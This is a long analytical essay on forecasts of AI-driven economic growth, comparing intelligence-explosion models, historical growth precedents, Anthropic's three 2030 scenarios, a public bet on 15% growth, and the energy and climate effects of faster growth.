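Bloom's estimates, in which research has to grow 3.1% a year to keep technology growing 1%, allow a rough check of whether that is enough for a century of progress. Over a hundred years at that pace, the world would do about 650 times as much research as it does this year. To do that much in ten years, research effort would have to average about 65 times today's level. In the example, total research passes that level in the fourth year. The check is optimistic because it assumes that AI can do every part of research and that a thousand researchers working at once are as useful as a thousand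 working one after another.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some areas would speed up much more than others. They expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can get far by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would gain less because they need slow or expensive experiments. Institutions are slower still. In 2020, a key American meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results, partly because the regulator has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. This is the bottleneck model applied to research, and it is a reason to doubt that a century of progress would arrive evenly.

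### Robots that build robots

More research does not by itself produce more houses or cars. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an explosive expansion of industry, and Davidson and Rose Hadshar made the case for one in 2025. They argue that robots could do physical work, including building factories and more robots, so human labor would no longer limit physical production.

How fast such an economy could grow depends on how much it reinvests and how long its machines take to produce their own value. Jones and Tonetti assume that American capital is worth two and a half years of output, that the country invests 20% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. New investment then adds 8% a year to the capital stock, for net growth of 3%. For capital to grow 30% a year at the same rate of investment, it would have to produce its own value in about seven months. If the economy invested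 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done, 14 months would be enough.

More workers per machine would shorten the time, because many machines stand idle when nobody is there to run them. With α at 0.35 in the production equation, cutting the time from two and a half years to seven months takes about ten times as many workers for the same stock of machines. Robots would have to supply that labor. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot in 2015. Adding one such robot to each $15,000 AI worker would raise the investment required for explosive growth in their model from 20% of output to more than 80%. The case for an industrial explosion therefore depends on robots becoming much cheaper or much more productive, which is possible if firms build them in huge numbers.

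Industry grew quickly in the postwar precedents, but much more slowly than 30% a year. Japan's output took about eight years to double even at the height of its boom. China sustained growth of around 10% a year for long periods, and 15% is possible in a single year. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that 15% with AI's help would not be much of a stretch. But Japan and China were copying existing technology and had farm workers to move into factories, so 30% growth at the technological frontier would be a larger step than a simple doubling.

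### AI that improves AI

Automated research could feed back most directly on AI itself. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a model by Davidson, Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) in which AI can do research as well as people. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers on the same chips. With computing power C, efficiency grows at the rate:

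growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

δ sets the overall speed. λ measures how well researchers add up. At 1, twice as many get twice as much done, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next come faster, and with C fixed the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If β is larger, progress slows down.

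Bloom's estimates put λ at only about a third of β for the American economy as a whole. At that ratio, software research would slow down unless the number of chips also grew. AI software may well differ from the average industry, but Ord does not estimate λ or β for it. Developers could also spend their profits on more chips, which would raise C and make acceleration easier. Erdil and Besiroglu's review describes this feedback through output, which can cause acceleration even when software progress alone is not enough.

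Near the boundary, a small change in λ or β can reverse the answer. Suppose efficiency triples in the first year and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, growth becomes infinite after about nine years, but if β is 0.7, it never does. Yet by the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, the growth rate has only doubled in the first case and halved in the second, so measurement noise could easily hide the difference early on.

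Ord's main objection is that these equations treat improvement as continuous, when AI systems improve in rounds. People or AI systems must design, train and deploy a better model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, so efficiency stays finite, however large the gain from each round.

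If the first round takes two years and each round doubles the speed of AI research, the rounds take 24 months, 12, 6 and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. But if no round can take less than a month, AI research is 32 times as fast after five rounds, or nearly four years, and then doubles in speed every month. That growth is extremely fast but still exponential. In Ord's model, a true singularity needs the generation time (the length of a round) to fall towards zero quickly enough, though the improvement from each round can be small and even shrink slowly.

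Ord therefore expects strong feedback to usually produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. Growth would then enter a fast exponential phase and eventually plateau. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would not prove that a singularity was coming. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. Even without feedback, AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, which is the pace in MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment.

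The rest of the economy would limit how much very fast progress in AI software could raise output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if software, about 2% of American output, became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by only about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 1/2. If AI did the same for all work done at a computer, which they put at a third of output, the gain would be 50%. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, that gain would be just under 20%, or roughly nine years of ordinary American growth.

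## 2026: which period of history should an AI growth forecast start from?

Economists can barely measure some of the numbers that determine how far AI could raise growth, such as the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Many forecasters therefore assume that the future will resemble some period of the past, and their forecasts depend a good deal on which period they pick. Halperin, writing in November 2026, narrows the choice to two periods and leaves it to the reader. A forecaster can start from the past 150 years, when output per person in the United States grew a steady 2% a year, or from the whole of history, over which world output has taken less and less time to double.

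### Doubling in 35 years or in 23

Halperin's doubling time of about 35 years fits American output per person, but world output doubles about every 23 years. The host of Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* puts it at 20 to 25 years. World output doubled every 14.5 years at the pace of the postwar boom, so its doubling time has since lengthened by eight or nine years. Using Halperin's figure would overstate that increase as about twenty years and make the long acceleration seem more completely over than it is.

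Halperin's other figures allow a fairer comparison because they follow a single growth rate through time. That rate rose tenfold from 0.01% a year before the Industrial Revolution to 0.1% around 1750, and tenfold again to 1% around 1870, but has only doubled since, to 2%. Someone in 1870 who expected another tenfold rise over the next 120 years or so would have forecast growth of 10% a year in about 1990.

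Besiroglu defends the longer view in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth in Asterisk. Industrial economies grew much faster than farming ones, and farming societies probably grew much faster than foragers, so Besiroglu calls an acceleration of the size under debate "something of a historical norm". The comparison with foragers is weaker, because Zahid and colleagues found that early European farming populations grew no faster than foragers in North America.

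### The postwar boom as another starting point

The postwar boom also belongs on the list, though Halperin does not include it. A forecaster who started there would expect the growth rate to jump within a few years, stay high for a couple of decades and then fall back. That path matches neither steady 2% growth nor endless acceleration.

A forecast based on the postwar boom depends on whether it uses world or American growth. World output grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster in 1950–73 than in 1913–50, and the same increase on top of today's 3% would give about 6%. American output per person grew 0.8 points faster, which on top of 2% gives 2.8%. If AI raises productivity in the richest countries first, the American figure is the better guide, and the world figure becomes relevant only when poorer countries start copying them. Even 0.8 points is somewhat high, because 1913–50 includes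 the Depression and two world wars. Compared with 1870–1913, American growth rose by about 0.6 points.

### How big would a second Industrial Revolution be?

The economist Matt Clancy reaches the same 2.8% by a quite different method in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (July 2026). He compares the size of an acceleration with the normal variation in growth from year to year. People who expect explosive growth usually reason in multiples instead, arguing that growth once rose about tenfold, so it might do so again.

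Suppose, for example, that harvests and epidemics make growth in a farming economy swing by 4 percentage points in a normal year, and average growth then rises by 1 point, a quarter of the normal swing. In a modern economy where growth normally swings by 2 points, an equally unusual rise would be half a point. Applying Clancy's method to real data gives a modern equivalent of about 2.8% growth a year.

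Simple addition gives nearly the same answer. On Halperin's figures, growth rose by 0.9 points between 1750 and 1870, and adding that to 2% gives 2.9%. Growth also rose tenfold over that period, and multiplying 2% by ten gives 20%. The multiple depends heavily on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If growth around 1750 was 0.03% a year instead of 0.1%, the multiple is 33 and the forecast becomes 67%, while the forecast by addition rises only to just under 3%. This is a good reason to distrust the multiples, but it is not clear that year-to-year variation is the right yardstick either, since bad harvests and recessions have little to do with what a new technology can achieve.

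A deeper disagreement is about what makes growth accelerate. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an online essay, presents evidence that growth took off in the Industrial Revolution because new technology let economies expand without more land, which had limited production until then. AI could let them expand without more labour. On this account, the Industrial Revolution is relevant because it removed a bottleneck, but the size of that jump in growth is a poor guide to the size of a new one. By the essay's own account, current data are not very informative about how close AI is to removing the labour bottleneck. The biggest unknown in the essay is the labour share of the AI supply chain, meaning how much of the cost of making AI still goes to people. The larger that share, the more labour each extra AI system requires.

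Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, proposes the shortest period, the last three to five years. Economists calibrate their models on the past 40 years or more, and Coey asks whether recent AI progress is important new information that should change the models themselves. However, Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Someone who had known this in 1970 might easily have forecast an unrecognisable economy, but American growth stayed at about 2%. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that AI might be able to replace workers in general, which computers could not do.

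### Thinking in levels

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas suggest that people would make better forecasts if they first asked how much richer the country will be in 15 years, and only then worked out the yearly growth rate. Someone who expects Americans to be twice as rich by 2041 is forecasting growth of 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich by then would take 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make them a hundred times as rich as they are now.

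Growth would rise to its new rate gradually, so faster growth in the later years would have to make up for slower growth in the early ones. If growth starts at 2% and rises by the same amount each year, it has to reach about 7.5% in the final year for output to double in 15 years.

The predictions Moll and Imas have in mind look stranger when expressed as the size of the economy rather than its growth rate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10–15% a year, which would make the economy four to eight times as large after 15 years. At Aschenbrenner's 30%, it would be about 50 times as large. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but it could also mean two doublings in a decade, which would take only about 15% a year.

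Asking about levels is useful, but it tends to implicitly favor the 150-year starting point, because most people's sense of a plausible level comes from a lifetime of 2% growth. Few Japanese in 1950 would have predicted that they would be almost six times as rich in 1973.

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they show that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion in output too, once machines replace labour. But they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for the United States, the country at the frontier. The world economy grew at that pace during the postwar boom. The American economy averaged 3.9% in those years, so even this cautious baseline is faster than the country's best quarter-century since the war.

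Their case against double-digit growth is that it requires five conditions to hold together. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces instead of shifting their money to things it cannot supply, such as care and scarce materials. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in making it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much value. AI also has to automate research well enough for technological progress to take off. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about one in six.

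The five are surely not independent, since very capable AI would help with most of them, and not all of them are necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation reaches 30% growth from cheap AI workers alone, without new ideas, and Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15% with hardly any help from faster research. A few years of double-digit growth might not need faster research, though an explosion that lasted for decades probably would.

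### The bet on 15% growth

In August 2026 Moll made a bet on this question, with the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 against William MacAskill, who staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who staked $25,000 each. MacAskill had earlier imagined, with Moorhouse, a century of progress in a decade.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count towards the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

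At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. That figure is presumably lower than the chance MacAskill's side believes it has and higher than the chance Moll's side would give it, so it is neither side's forecast. People who expect explosive growth may also hold out for better odds, because they would probably be rich anyway if they won, and the winnings would be worth less to them. MacAskill's case is a little different because any winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

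The bet tests only part of the argument. Moll would win if growth were 12% in 2032, even though that would badly damage the claim that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely. Explosive growth that began in 2036 would not count.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 start from the share of work people now do with AI, rather than from a period of history, and show what would follow if that share rose. In their model, AI's effect on the economy depends on the share of tasks it could be used for, multiplied by the share of those tasks where people use it, multiplied by the productivity gain when they do.

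| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where people use it | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | | 50 | 25 | 0 |
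| Output growth, % a year | | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

By the table's deliberately cautious count, people do 1.4% of American work with AI today. By 2030 that share triples in the modest scenario, rises almost ninefold in the substantial one and rises about 21-fold in the extreme one. The growth rates in the bottom row cover only the twelve months to January 2030. In the extreme scenario, growth averages about 10% a year from mid-2026, and most of the acceleration comes after 2027.

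Most of the extra output in the extreme scenario comes from investment. Output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but TFP is only 13% higher, and a 56% larger capital stock accounts for most of the rest. In this respect the scenario resembles the American boom after the war, when more than half of the extra productivity growth came from investment. If capital is hard to raise, the output gain falls to 21%, and if firms can raise as much as they want at today's return, it rises to 43%.

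Research adds surprisingly little, because physical work still slows it. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also leaves out advances in robots and assumes there will be enough demand for the extra output, an assumption Moll and Imas doubt.

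Anthropic reports that some of the outside economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

The American public's expectations fall in the middle. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, asking when AI would be able to do various jobs, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, and then ran the answers through the model. The median respondent's answers imply growth of 5.3% in 2030, almost exactly the rate in the substantial scenario. Respondents did not forecast growth themselves, and their answers varied widely. About 30% thought AI would save no time on a task suited to it, while 49% thought it would cut the time at least in half.

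Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has promoted the extreme case. According to Financial Express, Clark told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, and admitted that this sounded far-fetched. The modest scenario gives $34 trillion. But in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, Clark expects AI to get very good quickly but spread through the economy more slowly than people think. That sounds more like the substantial scenario, because fast adoption is one of the main features of the extreme one.

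### Comparisons with the internet, electricity and China

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) compares the modest growth scenario to the arrival of the internet and the substantial one to the internet and electricity arriving at once. It describes the extreme scenario as unprecedented.

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle writes that broadband internet added about a percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5% a year. She writes that the extreme scenario would be comparable to China's quarter-century of sustained growth.

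Neither comparison fits well. The modest scenario adds less than half a point to growth by 2030, well short of the full point Coyle gives for broadband alone, so a technology that matched the internet would do better than "modest". Growth in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, was 4.7%, close to the substantial scenario's 5.4%. China never kept up anything like the extreme scenario's 15.4% for long. Maddison's figure for 1978–2003 is 7.9% a year, which multiplied output almost sevenfold in 25 years, whereas growth of 15.4% would multiply it more than 35-fold. Branko Milanović's estimate for 1978–2022 is higher, at 8.1% a year per person (quoted by the historian Adam Tooze, in *Modern growth surges*), but that is still little more than half the extreme rate.

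Coyle argues more broadly that a transforming technology tends to add little to measured growth once it becomes cheap. In the mid-nineteenth century people had to work three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light, and by the late twentieth century it took them less than half a second. Yet generating electricity is now only about 2% of British output, and printing 0.5%. If AI makes much mental work abundant, its share of output should shrink in the same way, and growth will depend on whatever people still find scarce, which Coyle guesses will be trust and human relationships. This is the bottleneck argument again, applied to consumer demand. It explains why growth might settle down after AI has spread, but it allows for a large one-off rise before then.

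### Few forecasts fall in the middle

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 forecasts that economists and research groups published between March 2023 and September 2025. In ten, AI adds 1.5 percentage points or less to annual growth, and in two more it adds 2.5 and 2.8 points. The remaining two forecast growth of 18% and 30% a year. Assuming ordinary growth of 2%, none of the forecasts implies total growth between about 5% and 18% a year, a range that includes all of Japan's and China's boom years.

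Differences in method explain much of the gap. Daron Acemoglu, who has the lowest figure, estimates that AI can affect 20% of American tasks and that automating 23% of those will be profitable within ten years. That is 4.6% of all tasks, with an average saving of 27% in labour costs on each. From this, Acemoglu calculates a TFP gain of at most 0.71% over the decade. Most of the small forecasts use some version of this calculation. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose baseline gives 18%, assume that AI will be able to do every task within 20 years. The 30% comes from Epoch AI's simulation, in which spending on computing grows about fifty-fold. Ege Erdil, its lead author, does not expect average growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years.

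The low-end estimates are becoming outdated. Acemoglu assumed AI would take ten years to affect 4.6% of tasks, but Anthropic's modest scenario reaches 4% by 2030.

Only a few of the 14 forecasts are explicitly based on a historical period. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points if it matches electricity in 1920s Europe, and by 0.8 points if it matches the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Goldman Sachs economists put the gain at about 1.5 points, roughly the boost they credit to the electric motor and the personal computer. They expect it only after wide adoption, which in past cases came about 20 years after the breakthrough.

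The growth rates in Cunningham's column are not directly comparable. Some are for Europe and others for the United States, and they variously measure TFP, output, or output per hour. The 18% and 30% are total growth rates, while the small figures are additions to growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) converts a similar range, 0.1% to 30%, into dollars and finds a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. That gap must be a sum over the decade, because even at 30% growth American output in 2035 alone would be about $300–400 trillion.

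In surveys, economists give answers near the bottom of the range. Those surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.5% a year even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. The Clark Center, which polls panels of well-known economists, asked whether AI would bring a "substantial" increase in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe, and whether it would do much more than the internet had. Neither question gives a number, so an economist who expected an extra half a percentage point of growth and one who expected an extra ten could both agree.

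### Forecasts beside the historical record

The table shows all forecasts as total output growth. Where a forecaster gives only the growth added by AI, the table includes another 2% for ordinary American growth.

| Period or forecast | Economy | Growth, % a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast, 2024 | United States | about 2.1 | 34 |
| Anthropic, modest | United States | 2.4 | 29 |
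| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | United States | 3.5 | 20 |
| Goldman Sachs forecast, 2023 | United States | about 3.5 | 20 |
| **Postwar boom, 1950–73** | United States | 3.9 | 18 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | United States | 4–5 | 14–18 |
| **Best year of the 1990s, 1999** | United States | 4.7 | 15 |
| **Postwar boom, 1950–73** | World | 4.9 | 14.5 |
| Anthropic, substantial | United States | 5.4 | 13 |
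| **Growth miracle, 1978–2003** | China | 7.9 | 9 |
| **Postwar boom, 1950–73** | Japan | 9.3 | 8 |
| Amodei | Rich countries | 10–15 | 5–7 |
| Anthropic, extreme | United States | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline | United States | 18 | 4 |
| Epoch AI's simulation, 2035 | World | 30 | 2.6 |

The substantial scenario is the natural meaning of "another postwar boom" because its growth rate is close to the postwar world's 4.9%. But most of that growth came from other countries catching up with America, whereas the scenario has America growing that fast on its own.

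The rows also cover different lengths of time. Japan's 9.3% is an average over 23 years, while Anthropic's rates hold for a single year at the end of a run. A single year of 10% growth would be far less remarkable than a generation of it, and China has had several such years. Even the United States, the leading economy, grew 17–19% a year from 1941 to 1943 as it mobilised for war, according to official figures. But no leading economy has grown at double-digit rates for many years in peacetime.

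The term "Great Acceleration", which Earth-system scientists use for the postwar period, rarely appears in this debate. Halperin, Moll and Imas, Anthropic's economists and Coyle all discuss growth without using it. The period itself comes up more often, but only three of the ten works here that compare AI with an earlier time use the postwar decades. The other seven use the Industrial Revolution, the spread of electricity, the 1990s or another period. Of the three, Karger and colleagues mention American growth after the war, Besiroglu mentions East Asia's double-digit catch-up growth, and Epoch's researchers compare one result, 12% growth with 40% of tasks automated, with East Asia's peak years. None of them discusses the world boom as a whole at length. Economists who do study it, such as Krugman, tend to use it as a caution that a boom can happen with little need for a new invention.

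### The American economy in late 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. That is faster than the average of the postwar boom and within Moll and Imas's baseline. But this is only one quarter's growth, and part of it came from the rush to build data centres, which raises output during construction whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out of their model.

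Output per hour is the better test, and its growth looks ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it rose 2.1% over the past year in non-farm businesses, near the bottom of the range of growth rates over the past two years. In Maddison's figures, it grew 2.8% a year during the boom. The effect of AI is harder to isolate. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America's economists put it at 0.1% so far, against world growth of 3.5%, though they expected it to become about ten times larger. If they mean yearly growth, the larger effect would be about one percentage point, the same as Coyle's figure for broadband.

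None of this shows which of Anthropic's scenarios is more likely, because they all start from the same point in mid-2026 and hardly diverge before 2028. A quiet economy now fits both the modest scenario and the very beginning of the extreme one. Anthropic's economists told Axios that the next year or two could reveal which path the country is on. The clearest early sign would probably be the share of work that people do with AI, which has to rise about 21-fold by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Most of that rise would have to come before growth reached double digits.

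## What a second acceleration would mean for energy and the environment

Forecasts of AI-driven growth are nearly always about economic output. The Great Acceleration was also a rise in energy use, material use and emissions, and half of the 24 graphs that chart it show its effects on the Earth. A second acceleration would add to the same pressures unless output has decoupled from energy and material use since 1950.

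### How closely energy has followed output

Energy use grew almost exactly as fast as world output in the first half of the twentieth century. After 1950 growth in both sped up, but output grew faster than energy use.

| Period | World output, % a year | Energy use, % a year | Energy per unit of output, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| 1950–2015 | about 3.8 | 2.6 | −1.2 |
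| Past decade | 3.1 | 1.4 | −1.7 |

Between 1950 and 2015, output grew about elevenfold and energy use fivefold, so a dollar of output took less than half as much energy in 2015 as in 1950. Energy use probably tracked output more closely during the boom, when oil was cheap, than after the price shocks of the 1970s. The energy figures up to 2015 come from Head and colleagues. The latest energy figure comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, and is reported in Oil & Gas 360's *Data Centers Drove Half of U.S. Power Demand Growth in 2025* (2026).

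World energy use has grown more slowly than output, which is called relative decoupling. Absolute decoupling, in which energy use falls while output grows, has not happened worldwide. At today's rate of output growth, energy per unit of output would have to fall 3% a year to hold energy use steady, nearly twice as fast as it does now. The yearly increase in energy use has also become larger. It averaged 6.4 exajoules between 1950 and 2015, and 1.4% growth on today's much larger total adds about 8.

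Electricity has moved the other way. In 2024 demand for it grew faster than the world economy, for the first time in three decades outside a crisis, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Some of that growth comes from people switching from other fuels, for example by buying electric cars. Electricity is also getting cleaner. Ye and colleagues cite an IEA projection that emissions per unit of electricity will fall 3.6% a year from 2025 to 2027. But the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that demand will grow 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, so the power sector's emissions would hardly change.

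### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), or 1.7% of the world's total. That was 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The latest official projection is in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA projects data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. The IEA expects shortages of memory chips, power equipment and grid connections to keep the figure from being higher.

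The increase of about 515 terawatt-hours comes to 0.4 exajoules a year, roughly 6% of the average yearly rise in world energy use between 1950 and 2015. A coal or gas plant burns two or three units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity, so the share could be nearer 15% if fossil fuels supplied all of it. Either way, data centres alone are a small addition by postwar standards. They matter much more in some places, and accounted for half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025.

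The IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise 70% by 2030, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. By then, gas would supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and coal would supply about half of the electricity for those in China. The IEA still expects data centres to produce only about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035.

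Efficiency gains have not stopped this demand from growing. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Many of the tasks changed over that time, and generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Had the tasks stayed the same, their number would have had to grow about 15-fold to use that much electricity.

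AI-driven growth may add more to energy demand than data centres do. The IEA estimates that this growth could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, while data centres would use about 0.6% of the world's energy in 2030. It expects the effect to be limited because most of the growth would be in rich countries' knowledge-intensive services, which use relatively little energy. Known uses of AI could also save about 3% of the energy that consumers use, if firms adopted them widely. But the IEA built its demand estimate from task-by-task productivity gains, the method behind most of the small growth forecasts, so the estimate covers a modest boost to growth, not a second acceleration.

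### An AI boom in a climate model

In August 2026, Ye and colleagues modelled a larger boom using DICE, a model of the economy and the climate that the economist William Nordhaus first developed. In DICE, output causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. A planner divides output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. Ye and colleagues added an AI sector that speeds up productivity growth and automates work. The sector also produces emissions, helps other industries cut theirs, and helps society cope with climate damage.

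They ran two scenarios, one in which AI does about as much for growth as earlier information technology did and one in which it does as much as an industrial revolution. Except where noted in the table, governments do little about climate change, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises 2.5% a year.

| | No AI boom | Like information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
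|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person in 2100, % a year | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes of CO₂ | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100, °C | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Peak warming in later centuries, °C | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Warming by 2100 with the best carbon tax, °C | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs | | 21% | 27% |
| The same, with the best carbon tax | | 3.6% | 1.1% |

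Ye and colleagues base the growth rate in the industrial-revolution scenario on past revolutions. They estimate that the first industrial revolution multiplied growth by 2.5, the second by 2.24 and the digital revolution by 2.08, and they multiply the model's 1.8% by a similar factor. The digital estimate is doubtful because it starts from 1.20%, the same rate they give for the years after the second revolution, and so seems to skip the postwar boom. In Maddison's figures, growth in world output per person halved after 1973.

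Multiplying the growth rate rather than adding to it also makes a great difference, as in Clancy's comparison with the Industrial Revolution. The first Industrial Revolution raised growth from about 0.2% to 0.5% a year, and the second from 0.54% to 1.20%. Adding those increases to 1.8% gives only 2.1–2.5%, close to the scenario based on information technology.

In the information-technology scenario, a larger economy adds 12.8 billion tonnes to emissions in 2100 and AI equipment adds 9.9 billion. In the other scenario, the equipment adds 40.4 billion tonnes, more than a hundred times what the IEA expects from data centres in 2035. That result assumes that AI equipment gets cleaner no faster than the rest of the economy after 2050. If data centres ran mainly on clean power, most of those emissions would disappear. AI would add nothing to emissions overall only if its uses in other industries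 cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by 28% in the information-technology scenario, or by about 90% in the other.

In these results, a carbon tax does not reduce investment in AI. In the industrial-revolution scenario, the planner invests 5.1% of output in AI in 2100 if governments do little about the climate, and 12.7% if they hold warming to 2°C, because climate damage would otherwise reduce the returns on that investment.

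How much warming is acceptable depends mainly on how much damage it is estimated to do. DICE assumes that 3°C of warming reduces output by 3.1% and 4.5°C reduces it by 7%, which are small losses compared with the gains from an industrial revolution. Under the most severe alternative estimate that Ye and colleagues tried, climate costs exceeded all the gains from AI in the information-technology scenario if governments did little. Under that estimate, the best policy kept warming to about 2°C in both scenarios.

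### What faster growth would require

Unlike the work above, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, published in February 2026 by the ecological economist Daniel O'Neill and four colleagues, covers very high growth rates, such as 15% or 30% a year. It fits a trend of 2.07% a year to world output per person since 1950, then replaces the trend with growth rates from five published forecasts. In one, which draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, output falls to zero in 2031 because AI has killed everyone. The table extends the other four to 2050.

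| Scenario | Growth of output per person | Output per person in 2050 (2025 = 1) | Yearly fall in energy per unit of output that would keep energy use per person steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 2.07% | 1.7 | 2.0% |
| Modest growth (Acemoglu) | 2.19% | 1.7 | 2.1% |
| Widespread adoption (Goldman Sachs) | 2.74% until 2035 | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| Baseline AGI (Korinek and Suh) | rising to 18% by 2045 | 15 | 10% |
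| Intelligence explosion (Aschenbrenner) | 30% from 2028 | 490 | 22% |

Energy use per unit of output has recently fallen by about 1.7% a year. The two slower AI scenarios hardly change the problem the world already has, but the two faster ones would need energy efficiency to improve 6 to 13 times as fast as it does now. Forecasters cannot assume that efficiency will improve faster when output grows faster. Output grew faster in 1950–2015 than in the past decade, but energy use per unit of output fell more slowly.

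O'Neill and colleagues conclude that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. They base this on the rebound effect, in which people use the savings from greater efficiency to produce and consume more, rather than on a model. The arithmetic supports them on energy, but we can infer less from it about the climate because energy can become cleaner while its use grows. Solar power was the largest source of new energy supply in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

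They propose hard caps on resource use, including data centres' energy use, rather than a carbon tax set to maximise consumption. They also want an economy that aims to meet everyone's needs within planetary boundaries instead of growing as fast as possible. Because growth forecasts run from 2% to 30%, a cap has the advantage of guaranteeing the limit at any growth rate, while a tax has to be reset each time the forecast changes.

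### How long growth can last

Even ordinary growth has a limit. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the world economy kept growing 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

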